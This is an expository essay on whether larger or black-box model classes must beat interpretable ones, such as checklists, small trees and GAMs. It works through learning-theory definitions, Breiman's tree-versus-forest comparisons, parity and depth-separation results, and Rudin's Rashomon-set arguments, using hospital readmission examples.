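# Must a more powerful model class outperform an interpretable one? The size of the solution space and the evidence

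## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning fits a model to past cases in order to predict new ones. A hospital might use the records of thousands of former patients to predict which of today's patients will be back within a month. It could fit a short checklist that a nurse can work through on paper, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, whose arithmetic nobody can follow. Many people assume that the checklist will be easier to understand, that the network will be more accurate, and that the hospital cannot have both advantages in one model. *Transparent AI* (2025) calls this "a common perception". Researchers usually call it the accuracy-interpretability trade-off.

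A common argument for a trade-off between interpretability and performance is that an unrestricted family of models contains vastly more possible solutions than a family restricted to what people can understand, so it must contain better ones and must therefore perform better. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses similar terms. It defines a model's expressivity as the "volume" of the space of functions the model can reach, and treats lost expressivity as the fundamental "cost" of an interpretable model.

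The argument from size runs together three claims:

- The best-in-class claim: the best model in a larger class is at least as good as the best model in a smaller class inside it.
- The margin claim: the best model in the larger class is better by an amount that matters for the task.
- The trained-model claim: the model that training actually delivers from the larger class is better than the one it delivers from the smaller class.

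The best-in-class claim has a one-line proof, given below. The margin claim holds for some tasks but not others, so it cannot be proved in general. A hospital choosing between a checklist and a network mostly cares about the trained-model claim, which depends on the task, the amount of data and the training method.

### Model classes and their errors

A model class, also called a hypothesis class or, loosely, a solution space, is the set of all models that a learning method can output. For example, all the possible checklists based on a patient's recorded facts form a model class. Two classes are nested when the larger contains every member of the smaller, as the class of decision trees with up to twenty questions contains every tree with up to five.

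Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply standard learning theory to nested classes of this kind. They write H for the full class and H_I for the subset of it that people judge interpretable. The risk of a model h is its expected error on new cases from the same source as the training data. For a yes/no prediction this is the probability of a wrong answer:

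R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

where x stands for the inputs and y for the true outcome. A readmission model that is wrong about 12 of every 100 future patients has a risk of 12 percent.

The approximation error of a class is the risk of its best member, whether or not training finds that member. If no checklist, however well chosen, gets below 12 percent, then 12 percent is the approximation error of checklists. Since every member of H_I is also a member of H, the lowest risk in H cannot be higher than the lowest risk in H_I:

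min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

That is the whole proof of the best-in-class claim. It holds for any subset, even one picked at random, so it does not depend on interpretability. The inequality also allows a tie, which occurs when the smaller class contains a model as good as any in the larger one.

The largest possible margin depends partly on label noise, the randomness in the outcome that remains when all inputs are known. Two patients with identical records may go home on the same day, and only one may return to the hospital. No model can predict that difference from the records, so label noise sets a minimum risk for every model class. If that minimum is 11.5 percent and the best checklist has a risk of 12 percent, a larger class can gain at most half a percentage point. Whether that gain matters depends on the use. It amounts to 5,000 fewer mistakes over a million decisions, but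 would be too small to notice on a ward with forty patients.

So far nothing has been trained. Estimation error is the extra risk of the trained model over the best model in its class, owed to limited data. A hospital that trains on 200 patients may end up with a tree at 16 percent risk when the best tree of that size has 11, and the missing five points are estimation error. The risk of a trained model is then the sum of two parts:

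risk of trained model = approximation error + estimation error

Moving to a larger class cannot raise the approximation error, but it may raise the estimation error. In an invented example, the best checklist has a risk of 12 percent and the best network 10 percent. Training on a few hundred patients adds one point to the checklist's risk and five to the network's, so the trained checklist has the lower risk, at 13 percent against 15. Training on a hundred thousand patients adds almost nothing to either, so the trained network's risk is about two points lower. The best-in-class claim and the margin claim hold in both cases, but the trained-model claim holds only with the larger dataset.

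Some of a trained model's shortfall can come from the search rather than the data. Optimization error is how much worse the model fits the training data than the best-fitting model in its class. For example, a program that grows a tree one question at a time may settle on a tree that makes 30 mistakes on the training records when another tree of the same size makes only 20. Dziugaite and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming a learner that always finds a best-fitting member of its class, a procedure known as empirical risk minimization.

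### Interpretable models and black boxes

Here, an interpretable model is one restricted in form so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. The restriction depends on the task and the audience. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses nearly the same definition, in which the model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain, for example that a prediction may only rise as a certain input rises. Dziugaite and colleagues don't specify a restriction and suppose only that someone can sort the members of H into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training sample. Researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable, but the inequality above holds however they sort them.

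Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Only the first meaning matters to the argument from size, because a three-line rule kept as a trade secret still belongs to a very small class.

Five kinds of model come up again and again in the comparisons.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If one input is the number of earlier admissions, anyone can see from its weight how much one more admission changes the prediction.

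A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A person can trace a tree of five questions by hand, but not one of five thousand, so the usual restriction is a limit on size.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per input, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs. Unlike a linear model, it can represent a risk that stays flat until age 70 and then climbs. People can plot and inspect each curve.

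A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions or takes a majority vote. A person might read any one tree, but nobody can follow the combined prediction.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, and training adjusts the weights. The intermediate quantities have no assigned meaning and interact with one another, which makes a large network the standard example of a black box.

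Some of these classes nest exactly. A straight line is one kind of curve, so every linear model is also a GAM. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a network without a hidden layer is a linear predictor. Other pairs nest only roughly. The output of a random forest changes in steps, so a forest can approximate a sloping line but never reproduce it. Gambhir and colleagues allow for this by counting model A as more expressive than model B if A can approximate every function that B can. Under that looser definition, the best-in-class claim holds to within the approximation error.

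### What the size of a solution space means

A solution space can be counted exactly when the inputs are yes/no. If the hospital records ten yes/no facts about each patient, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible records. An unrestricted class contains every function that assigns a yes or a no to each record, which makes 2^1024 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

A more restricted class contains only rules of the form "A and not B and C". For each of the ten facts, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or leave the fact out, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 rules. All of them are among the 2^1024 functions, so the smaller class is nested in the larger, which has about 3 × 10^303 times as many members.

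This ratio does not indicate where the good solutions lie. If patients come back exactly when they live alone and have no follow-up appointment, one of the 59,049 rules has a risk of zero, and no other function can improve on it. If instead patients come back exactly when the number of yes answers in their record is odd, and all records are equally common, no rule in the small class does much better than chance. Any rule that uses nine facts or fewer picks out as many records with an even number of yes answers as with an odd number, so it is wrong half the time. The best rule using all ten facts is wrong on 511 of the 1,024 records. The margin is therefore zero in the first case and almost fifty percentage points in the second, although the sizes of the two classes are the same in both.

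A larger class can also make training harder. If the hospital observes the outcomes for 100 different records, without noise, then 2^924 functions in the unrestricted class, about 1.4 × 10^278, fit those observations perfectly. For any other record, exactly half of these functions predict a return. The data give no basis for choosing between them, so the learning method has to favor some functions over others, for instance smoother or simpler ones.

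Counting models doesn't work when weights can take any value, because even a linear model with a single weight then has infinitely many versions. Theorists instead measure capacity, which is how many different patterns a class can fit. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no. The unrestricted class in the example has a VC dimension of 1,024. The class of "A and not B" rules has a VC dimension below 16, because 16 cases allow 65,536 combinations and there are only 59,049 rules.

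### How the dispute arose

The modern argument goes back to *Statistical Modeling*, an essay in which the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) divided his field into two cultures. One assumes a particular random process behind the data, while the other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman urged statisticians to take up the algorithmic approach, which he thought could be "more accurate and informative" even on small data sets. He also held that gaining accuracy generally means giving up simplicity.

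Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, immediately disagreed with Breiman in a published comment, saying that his own interpretable models, medium-sized trees with GAMs at the ends of the branches, were very accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts the exchange and supports Hoadley's position. Hoadley's evidence was limited to one company's work on one kind of problem, but it concerned trained models.

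*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It placed deep learning at the accurate and opaque extreme and decision trees at the explainable and less accurate one, but offered no measurements in support. A chart that went with the programme showed accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin attributes the chart to the call for proposals, but it is not among the six captioned figures there. It does appear in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (2017), a later slide deck by the programme's manager, Gunning, where the label on the explainability axis includes the word "notional".

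Rudin's paper, whose journal version came out in 2019, argues against the trade-off mainly by criticizing the chart. She objected that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale. She also questioned whether it was fair to draw conclusions about interpretable models in general by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She holds that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data have meaningful features. Her objection to the chart is sound, but the chart's lack of data is not evidence against the trade-off.

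Charts of this kind kept appearing. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight from other publications and complain that they assign a fixed degree of interpretability to each type of model, as if a decision tree with five questions were as readable as one with five thousand. Gambhir and colleagues drew another in 2026, with expressivity instead of accuracy on the vertical axis, and warned that their ranking of models by interpretability is subjective. The change of axis matters for the argument from size because expressivity is a property of a model class, while accuracy depends on the particular model and task.

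*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as "contentious in the literature" and reports that its opponents consider it theoretically sound but seldom observed in practice. In the terms above, they accept the best-in-class claim and doubt the trained-model claim.

The dispute is also partly about the word "necessarily". In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the trade-off as the claim that, on only some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability. Rudin denies that there is necessarily a trade-off, but she allows that there may be areas where a high-stakes decision requires a black box, though she had not come across one. Both positions could be true. A single comparison would not settle the claim as Crook and colleagues state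 it. If a network beats a checklist on some task, there may still be a better interpretable model that nobody has looked for.

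## The case that the larger class should win

Breiman (2001) called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma", after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. He wrote, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Breiman, who had helped create CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his preferred method by then, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

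### Breiman's comparisons

Breiman compared single CART trees with forests on ten data sets. For each of the five smaller ones, he trained on a random 90% of the cases, measured the error on the remaining 10%, and averaged the results of 100 such runs. The five larger ones came with separate test sets.

| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Forest, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
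| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest had the lower error on all ten datasets, by almost eleven percentage points on handwritten digits but only about one on diabetes. On the shuttle data it removed nearly nine-tenths of the errors, but that was a drop from about nine mistakes to about one in 14,500 test cases.

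A forest with one tree is a tree, so the two classes are nested, and the table gives trained models' errors on new cases. It is therefore direct evidence for the trained-model claim. Its main weakness is that CART picks one question at a time and never revisits earlier choices to find a better tree of the same size, so part of the gap may be optimization error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* makes this objection and adds that Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and CART trees as simple.

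Breiman also recommended enlarging the model class. A support vector machine looks for a flat boundary that separates two groups of cases by the widest possible gap. If no flat boundary separates them, one can add products of the inputs as extra inputs and try again. With products of up to four inputs, 30 original inputs turn into more than 40,000. On the handwritten digits, this method had an error of 4.1 percent, against 6.2 for the forest and 5.1 for a neural network built specially for the task. However, Breiman noted that the error on new cases grows if the boundary becomes too complex.

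His medical example is less clear-cut. Of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 had died, so predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability, had an error of 17.4 percent using all 19 inputs. The forest's error was 12.3 percent, about eight fewer mistakes among the 155 patients. The forest also identified two inputs, numbers 12 and 17, that carried almost all the predictive information and had not stood out in the regression's coefficients.

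Breiman then ran logistic regression on input 12 alone, and the error fell to 15.7 percent. The models that use only input 12 are a subset of those that can use all 19 inputs, so here the smaller class produced the better trained model. A forest that used only input 12 had an error of 14.3 percent, and since its prediction depends on a single number, anyone could plot it as a curve. The full forest's error was two percentage points lower, a difference of about three patients. The errors for input 12 alone are probably a little too low, because Breiman chose that input using the same patients.

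Breiman thought statisticians should not worry much about choosing between accuracy and interpretability. In his view, an analysis should provide accurate information about how inputs and outcomes are related, and interpretability is only one way of getting it. He recommended aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

### Fitting more is not yet predicting better

Gambhir and colleagues, the physicists who call lost expressivity the "cost" of an interpretable model, value expressivity most when the function to be learned is unknown or very complex. Their example is language, and they consider transformers, the networks behind current language models, ideal for it. Not knowing what the right function looks like is a good reason to prefer a large class, because choosing an interpretable form in advance rules out some functions, and the right one may be among them.

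But a more expressive model does not necessarily perform better. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a look-up table that stores the outcome of every training case. It fits any training data perfectly but has no predictive power on unseen cases. They say the best choice in science is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough.

The nesting inequality, which gives the best-in-class claim, requires only that every model in the interpretable class H_I also belong to the full class H. It therefore holds for error on the training data as well as for risk. The best-fitting model in H will fit past cases at least as well as the best-fitting model in H_I, even if the outcomes are coin flips. So a better fit to past cases, even a perfect one, is no evidence that the larger class will predict better.

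### Universal approximation

People who expect neural networks to win often appeal to universal approximation theorems, which Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, survey. George Cybenko proved one of the first in 1989. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of intermediate quantities between the inputs and the output. For every continuous function f of d inputs between 0 and 1, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is such a network F with

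|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x.

Cybenko assumed that each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that any continuous function that is not a polynomial also works.

Such a network is easy to understand when it has one input. Suppose the probability of readmission depends only on age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and changes by at most 2 percentage points whenever rescaled age changes by 0.01. The network can divide the age range into 200 equal intervals, with one hidden unit that switches on at the start of each. Each unit's weight equals the change in probability since the start of the previous interval. The output then changes in 200 steps and stays within one percentage point of the true curve.

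A decision tree with 200 leaves could produce exactly the same steps. Trees of unlimited size are also universal approximators, so universality does not distinguish black boxes from models that people call interpretable. A tree must be limited in size to be readable, and trees of limited size are not universal approximators.

A GAM is restricted in a different way. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed in the 1950s that every continuous function of d inputs has the form

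f(x) = Σ_q ψ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where p runs over the d inputs, q runs from 1 to 2d + 1, and every ψ and φ is a curve in one variable. For ten inputs that makes 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. A GAM without pairwise terms has just one inner sum, so it cannot represent two drugs that each lower a patient's risk when taken alone but raise it when taken together. The full formula can represent anything continuous, but its inner curves are not smooth in general, and plotting all 231 would hardly help a doctor.

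Universal approximation says nothing about how large the network must be, how much data it needs or whether training will find it. Size alone can be prohibitive. One standard construction divides the input space into small cells, and with ten intervals per input and 20 inputs there are 10^20 cells. Andrew Barron found a much better rate in 1993 for functions that do not oscillate too rapidly. With about m hidden units, the average squared error is at most

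4r²B²/m,

where r is the radius of the region the inputs come from and B measures how strongly the function oscillates. Doubling the number of units halves this bound, however many inputs there are, though B may itself grow with the number of inputs. Mukherjee and Talukdar deliberately leave training and performance on new data out of their survey.

### Functions on which a restriction must cost accuracy

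For some functions, limiting a model's size provably reduces its accuracy. The simplest is parity, the yes/no function from the earlier example in which patients come back exactly when their record has an odd number of yes answers.

A decision tree that checks one fact at a time must check every fact to determine whether the number of true ones is odd or even. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* gives a short proof. If the tree reaches an answer without checking some fact, changing that fact switches the count between odd and even but leaves the answer the same, so the answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Every branch must therefore check all n facts, which gives the tree 2^n leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 facts.

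A smaller tree doesn't come close. If all records are equally common, any branch that stops early is wrong on half of the records that reach it. A tree with m leaves therefore has a risk of at least

½ (1 − m/2^n).

With 20 facts and 1,000 leaves, already far too many to read, the risk is at least 49.95 percent.

A network with 20 hidden units computes the same function without error. The first unit switches on if at least one answer is yes, the second if at least two are, and so on up to 20. The network then adds up the units with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If five answers are yes, the first five units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are yes, the sum is 0. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) describes a similar design for brain-inspired chips, in which the number of units again grows only in proportion to the number of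 inputs.

So on this function, limiting oneself to readable trees lowers accuracy by almost fifty percentage points. A model that people can understand need not lose any accuracy, though, because "count the yes answers and see whether the total is odd" is a clear rule. With that count as an input, a tree needs only one question. The proof covers one kind of interpretable model with one set of inputs, and showing that every interpretable class must lose would take a much stronger argument.

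Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a comparable result about layers. His networks are made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every whole number k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the input space, from

- every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units;
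- every weighted sum of decision trees with at most 2^(k³) nodes in total.

For k = 3, the deep network has 93 units, while the trees fail even with 134 million nodes between them.

The proof uses a tent-shaped function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls straight back to 0. Feeding its output back into it doubles the number of peaks, so ten rounds give 512 peaks, and each round needs only a few more units. Adding units to the same layer, or nodes to a tree, adds peaks far more slowly. A function with few ups and downs cannot match one with many, so it is wrong on a large part of the input range.

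Sums of many trees are themselves black boxes, so the theorem also separates one kind of black box from another. It guarantees only one such function for each k, and a function with millions of evenly spaced peaks is unlikely to describe hospital readmissions. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that deep networks suit images, speech and language because those also have a layered structure. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition rather than a theorem, and whether real tasks resemble these functions has to be tested empirically.

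### The track record

Crook, Schlüter and Speith draw their argument from the history of machine learning on images and language. For a long time, they recall, researchers either designed their models' inputs by hand or derived simple ones with general-purpose algorithms, and neither approach performed well enough. Deep networks, which learn their own intermediate features during training, then overtook both, even on language, which people understand intuitively. Crook and colleagues conclude that some tasks probably depend on "hidden patterns", meaning complex, non-linear combinations of inputs that simple models may be unable to learn. In their view, knowing what a good feature would be is often not enough, because someone still has to express it in terms of pixels or fragments of words, and there may be too many such features to write by hand.

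Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a broader lesson in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have in the long run beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task, citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He was writing about how to spend research effort, not about the size of model classes. In chess, for instance, the winning method was a very large search through possible moves. But the lesson counts against interpretable models insofar as they depend on experts to choose the model's form or inputs.

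Scaling laws express the historical pattern as a formula. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and training, ten times as many adjustable numbers lowered their measure of error by about 16 percent. But these laws compare large networks with smaller ones that are also black boxes, so they can't show how well the best interpretable model would do on the same text.

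Larger models also need more training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers, a quarter as many as the company's earlier model Gopher, but they trained it on over four times as much text. Training both models took about the same amount of computing, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

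*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues against Breiman's view that accuracy conflicts with interpretability, but it acknowledges that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate image and language problems. It denies that they have made any comparable difference to problems with a lot of label noise.

A track record like this is inductive evidence. It directly supports the trained-model claim, since it consists of trained models' results, and it is strong evidence about the next task involving images or text. It is much weaker evidence about a table of patient records, where the inputs already have a meaning and two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. Large networks also had the benefit of more data, more computing power and, for the past decade, more researchers, so their success is not due to the size of the model class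 alone. The record also can't show that a black box is necessary. Decades of failure with simpler methods make it less likely that a good interpretable model of language exists, but they don't rule it out.

Crook and colleagues partly allow for this by making their claim depend on development time. They argue that on some tasks, developers with a fixed amount of time must choose between performance and explainability, while more time may improve both. A hospital with three months to build a model could face a trade-off that it would not face if it had three years.

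### From containing a better model to delivering one

To get from "the larger class contains a better model" to "the larger class will perform better", one has to compare what each class could achieve with what training actually gets out of it. Call the extra risk of a trained model over the best model in its class its shortfall, whether limited data or a poor search is to blame. The larger class H then delivers the better model exactly when

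approximation error of H_I − approximation error of H > shortfall in H − shortfall in H_I.

The nesting inequality guarantees only that the left side is not negative. It is large only if the interpretable class lacks something the task requires. Parity and Telgarsky's function show that this can happen, and the history of image recognition suggests that it sometimes does. This must be true of the best interpretable class that anyone could reasonably try, because beating a CART tree or a plain linear model leaves GAMs and better-chosen inputs untested.

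The right side depends partly on the data. A larger class gives training more ways to overfit (fit accidents of the sample), although very large networks often overfit less than their size would suggest.

The case also depends on whether training finds the good model. A small network can compute parity, but that network is hard to learn from examples. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) shows that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks by many small adjustments, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits. Even with three bits, *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) reports that four hidden units are enough but that training did not find that solution. With 20 bits, the network class's advantage over readable trees, on the left side of the inequality, is almost fifty percentage points. If the trained network does no better than guessing, its shortfall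 is fifty points, which cancels the whole advantage. On other tasks a larger class can make the search easier, so the size of the class does not determine whether training finds the good model.

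## The case that an interpretable model need not lose

Breiman also observed in his 2001 essay that a data set often has many quite different models with about the same error, which counts against his own Occam dilemma. He called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. He used it to criticize statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of how the data arose, since a very different model might fit just as well.

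Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the Rashomon effect makes the Occam dilemma disappear. If many different models do about equally well, she says, some of them are likely to be simple, and choosing a simple one then does not reduce accuracy. She applies this to most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. Her simple models are small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and they include GAMs and carefully optimized decision trees.

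Her view comes partly from a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Support vector machines and boosting, which adds up many small trees, did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem.

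*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring in which seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, all had a test accuracy between 69 and 74 percent. Such examples show that near-ties occur, and Rudin and her collaborators have also tried to work out mathematically when to expect them.

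### Rashomon sets and Rashomon ratios

The basic definitions come from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set of a class H contains every model whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest in the class:

Rashomon set = { h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + θ }

Here R̂(h) is the training error of h, and ĥ is the best-fitting model in H. If ĥ is wrong on 10 percent of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 11 percent or fewer.

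The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set:

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of H

Size means the number of models in a finite class, or volume if weights can take any value. But entering a patient's age in both years and days adds a dimension to the space of weights without adding any new predictions, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr also define a version of the ratio that counts distinct patterns of predictions on the data.

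The true Rashomon set, defined by risk instead of training error, contains every model in H whose risk is within a margin γ of the lowest in H.

### What a large Rashomon set guarantees

Theorem 3 in the 2019 paper concerns a finite class H and a smaller class H_I inside it. It assumes that H_I contains at least one model from the true Rashomon set of H, though nobody has to know which one. Write h* for the lowest-risk model in H and ĥ_I for the model in H_I that fits the training data best. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

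R(h*) − b√[(ln|H_I| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ R̂(ĥ_I) ≤ R(h*) + γ + b√[ln(1/ε) / 2n]

where n is the number of training cases, |H_I| is the number of models in H_I, and b is the largest possible loss on one case, which is 1 if one simply counts mistakes.

The upper limit follows from the assumption that some model in H_I has a risk of at most R(h*) + γ. That model doesn't depend on the training sample, so its error on the n training cases is unlikely to exceed its risk by more than the square-root term, just as a fair coin is unlikely to land heads much more than half the time in many flips. Because ĥ_I fits the training data at least as well as that model does, the same limit applies to the training error of ĥ_I.

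For the lower limit, every model in H_I has a risk of at least R(h*), because H_I lies inside H. The trained model may still appear to have a lower risk by chance. This is more likely when there are more models to choose from, which is why ln|H_I| appears on the left.

All this limits the trained model's training error. Limiting its risk takes one more step, which adds another square-root term containing ln|H_I|.

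Theorem 4 describes a case in which one can calculate how likely the assumption is to hold. Suppose that H_I is a random sample of H. In one of the paper's examples, H has 100,000 models, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, belong to the true Rashomon set. A model picked at random misses the set with probability 0.99, so the probability that 526 of them all miss it is about

0.99^526 ≈ 0.005.

The sample therefore has about a 99.5 percent chance of containing a good model. If the chance of an unlucky training sample is also half a percent, the whole guarantee holds with probability 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99 percent.

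Suppose the best of the 100,000 models has a risk of 10 percent, γ is one percentage point and there are 10,000 training cases. The best-fitting of the 526 models then has a training error of at most 12.6 percent and a risk of at most 15.0 percent. The same reasoning applied to all 100,000 models limits the risk to 14.5 percent. Using the smaller class lowers the limit by half a point, because fewer models can fit the training data well by chance, but the margin γ raises it by one point. The theorem therefore guarantees that the smaller class will not do much worse, but in this example it gives no reason to expect better performance.

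The number 526 hardly depends on the size of H. If 1 percent of a trillion models are good, a random sample of 526 almost certainly contains one. This counters the argument from size, because a vast class has no advantage over a small random sample from it when a reasonable fraction of its models are good.

### Readable models are not a random sample

In practice, good models make up a tiny share of a large class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated Rashomon ratios on 38 data sets, using decision trees seven questions deep and a margin of five percentage points. Even the ratios they call large were about 10^−37 percent, so a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 trees to give the same assurance as the 526 models in the example.

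Readable classes are far smaller than that. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are about 190 billion trees that ask exactly three questions on every branch. If we drew 190 billion of the deeper trees at random, the chance of getting at least one good tree would be about 2 in 10^28. Random sampling therefore can't explain why small trees often do well on real data.

The paper calls the random sample artificial, and its Theorem 9 replaces it with two conditions:

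- Covering: for every model in the Rashomon set of H, there is a model in H_I within a distance δ of it.
- Smoothness: on any case, the losses of two models differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the models.

If a ball of radius δ around a good complex model lies entirely inside the Rashomon set, every model in the ball is good. By the covering condition, at least one of them is simple. If the Rashomon set has room for four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four good simple models. This theorem uses training error, so it doesn't require knowing any model's risk.

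However, the two conditions limit how much worse the best simple model can fit even if the Rashomon set is small. Some simple model lies within δ of the best-fitting model in H, so its training error is at most Kδ higher. For example, if GAMs can match the predicted probabilities of every good network to within two percentage points, then the best GAM's average absolute error is at most two points worse than the best network's, whether good networks are common or rare. Assuming the covering condition therefore comes close to assuming what a defender of interpretable models has to show.

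Rudin and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because trees are universal approximators and small trees can substitute for deeper ones. But a tree has to be small to be readable. According to one result for smooth functions listed in the 2019 paper, a tree with 20 inputs needs about a million times as many leaves to halve its guaranteed error. Many real outcomes depend mainly on a few inputs, which makes a small cover more plausible, but someone has to check this for each problem. The condition fails completely on parity, where a tree with 1,000 leaves is hardly better than guessing.

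Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that Theorems 3 and 4 have a further problem. The true Rashomon set depends on unknown risks, so nobody can check whether it contains a simple model. They offer a partial remedy, a bound on the risk of any single model chosen in advance. With 10,000 cases, the chance that such a model's risk exceeds its training error by two percentage points or more is at most 0.03 percent. The guarantee is weaker for a model that training selects because it fits the data well.

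### How large a loss counts as no loss

The upper limit in Theorem 3 includes γ, so the guarantee allows the interpretable model to be worse by as much as γ, the chosen margin. "No trade-off" here means no trade-off larger than γ. If γ is zero, the true Rashomon set contains only the best models, so assuming that it contains a simple model means assuming that a simple model performs as well as the best one.

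The five-point margin in the 2019 experiments is generous. By that standard, single CART trees would count as equal to random forests on five of Breiman's ten data sets, including breast cancer, where the tree made twice as many mistakes as the forest. Breiman and Rudin could therefore both accept all of Breiman's results and still disagree about whether they show a trade-off.

A margin is reasonable if it reflects how much performance the user would gladly give up for a readable model. The Rashomon argument doesn't establish that amount, so it can't refute the margin claim.

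### How noise is supposed to favor simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. They describe four steps that lead from label noise to simple models.

The path begins with the variance of the loss. When one counts mistakes, a model with risk r has a loss of 1 on a share r of cases and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of r(1 − r). Flipping each yes/no label with probability ρ changes the risk to

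ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r.

If a model has a risk of 10 percent and noise flips 20 percent of the labels, its risk rises to 26 percent and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to risk. For models in the true Rashomon set, the 2023 paper gives an upper limit on how far risk can exceed training error. The main term of this limit is

√[2σ² ln(M/δ) / n],

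where σ² is the largest variance of the loss in the set, M is the number of models in the set, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the term grows by almost half. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the gap itself is wider, but in experiments with CART trees of fixed depth on four real data sets, the gap did widen as the researchers flipped more labels.

In the third step, an analyst notices the gap through cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and moves to a simpler model class because it predicts better. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step and found that as they added noise, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees and fewer trees for boosting.

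Finally, simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios. Allowing a tree another level of questions adds bad trees faster than good ones. The paper proves this for fully grown trees on yes/no inputs under two main assumptions: every leaf of a good tree is right on clearly more training cases than it is wrong on, and there are enough uninformative inputs that no good tree can use only those. Across 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees went from one level to seven, and as linear models went from one input to four. A larger ratio gives the analyst a better chance of finding an even simpler model that is still good.

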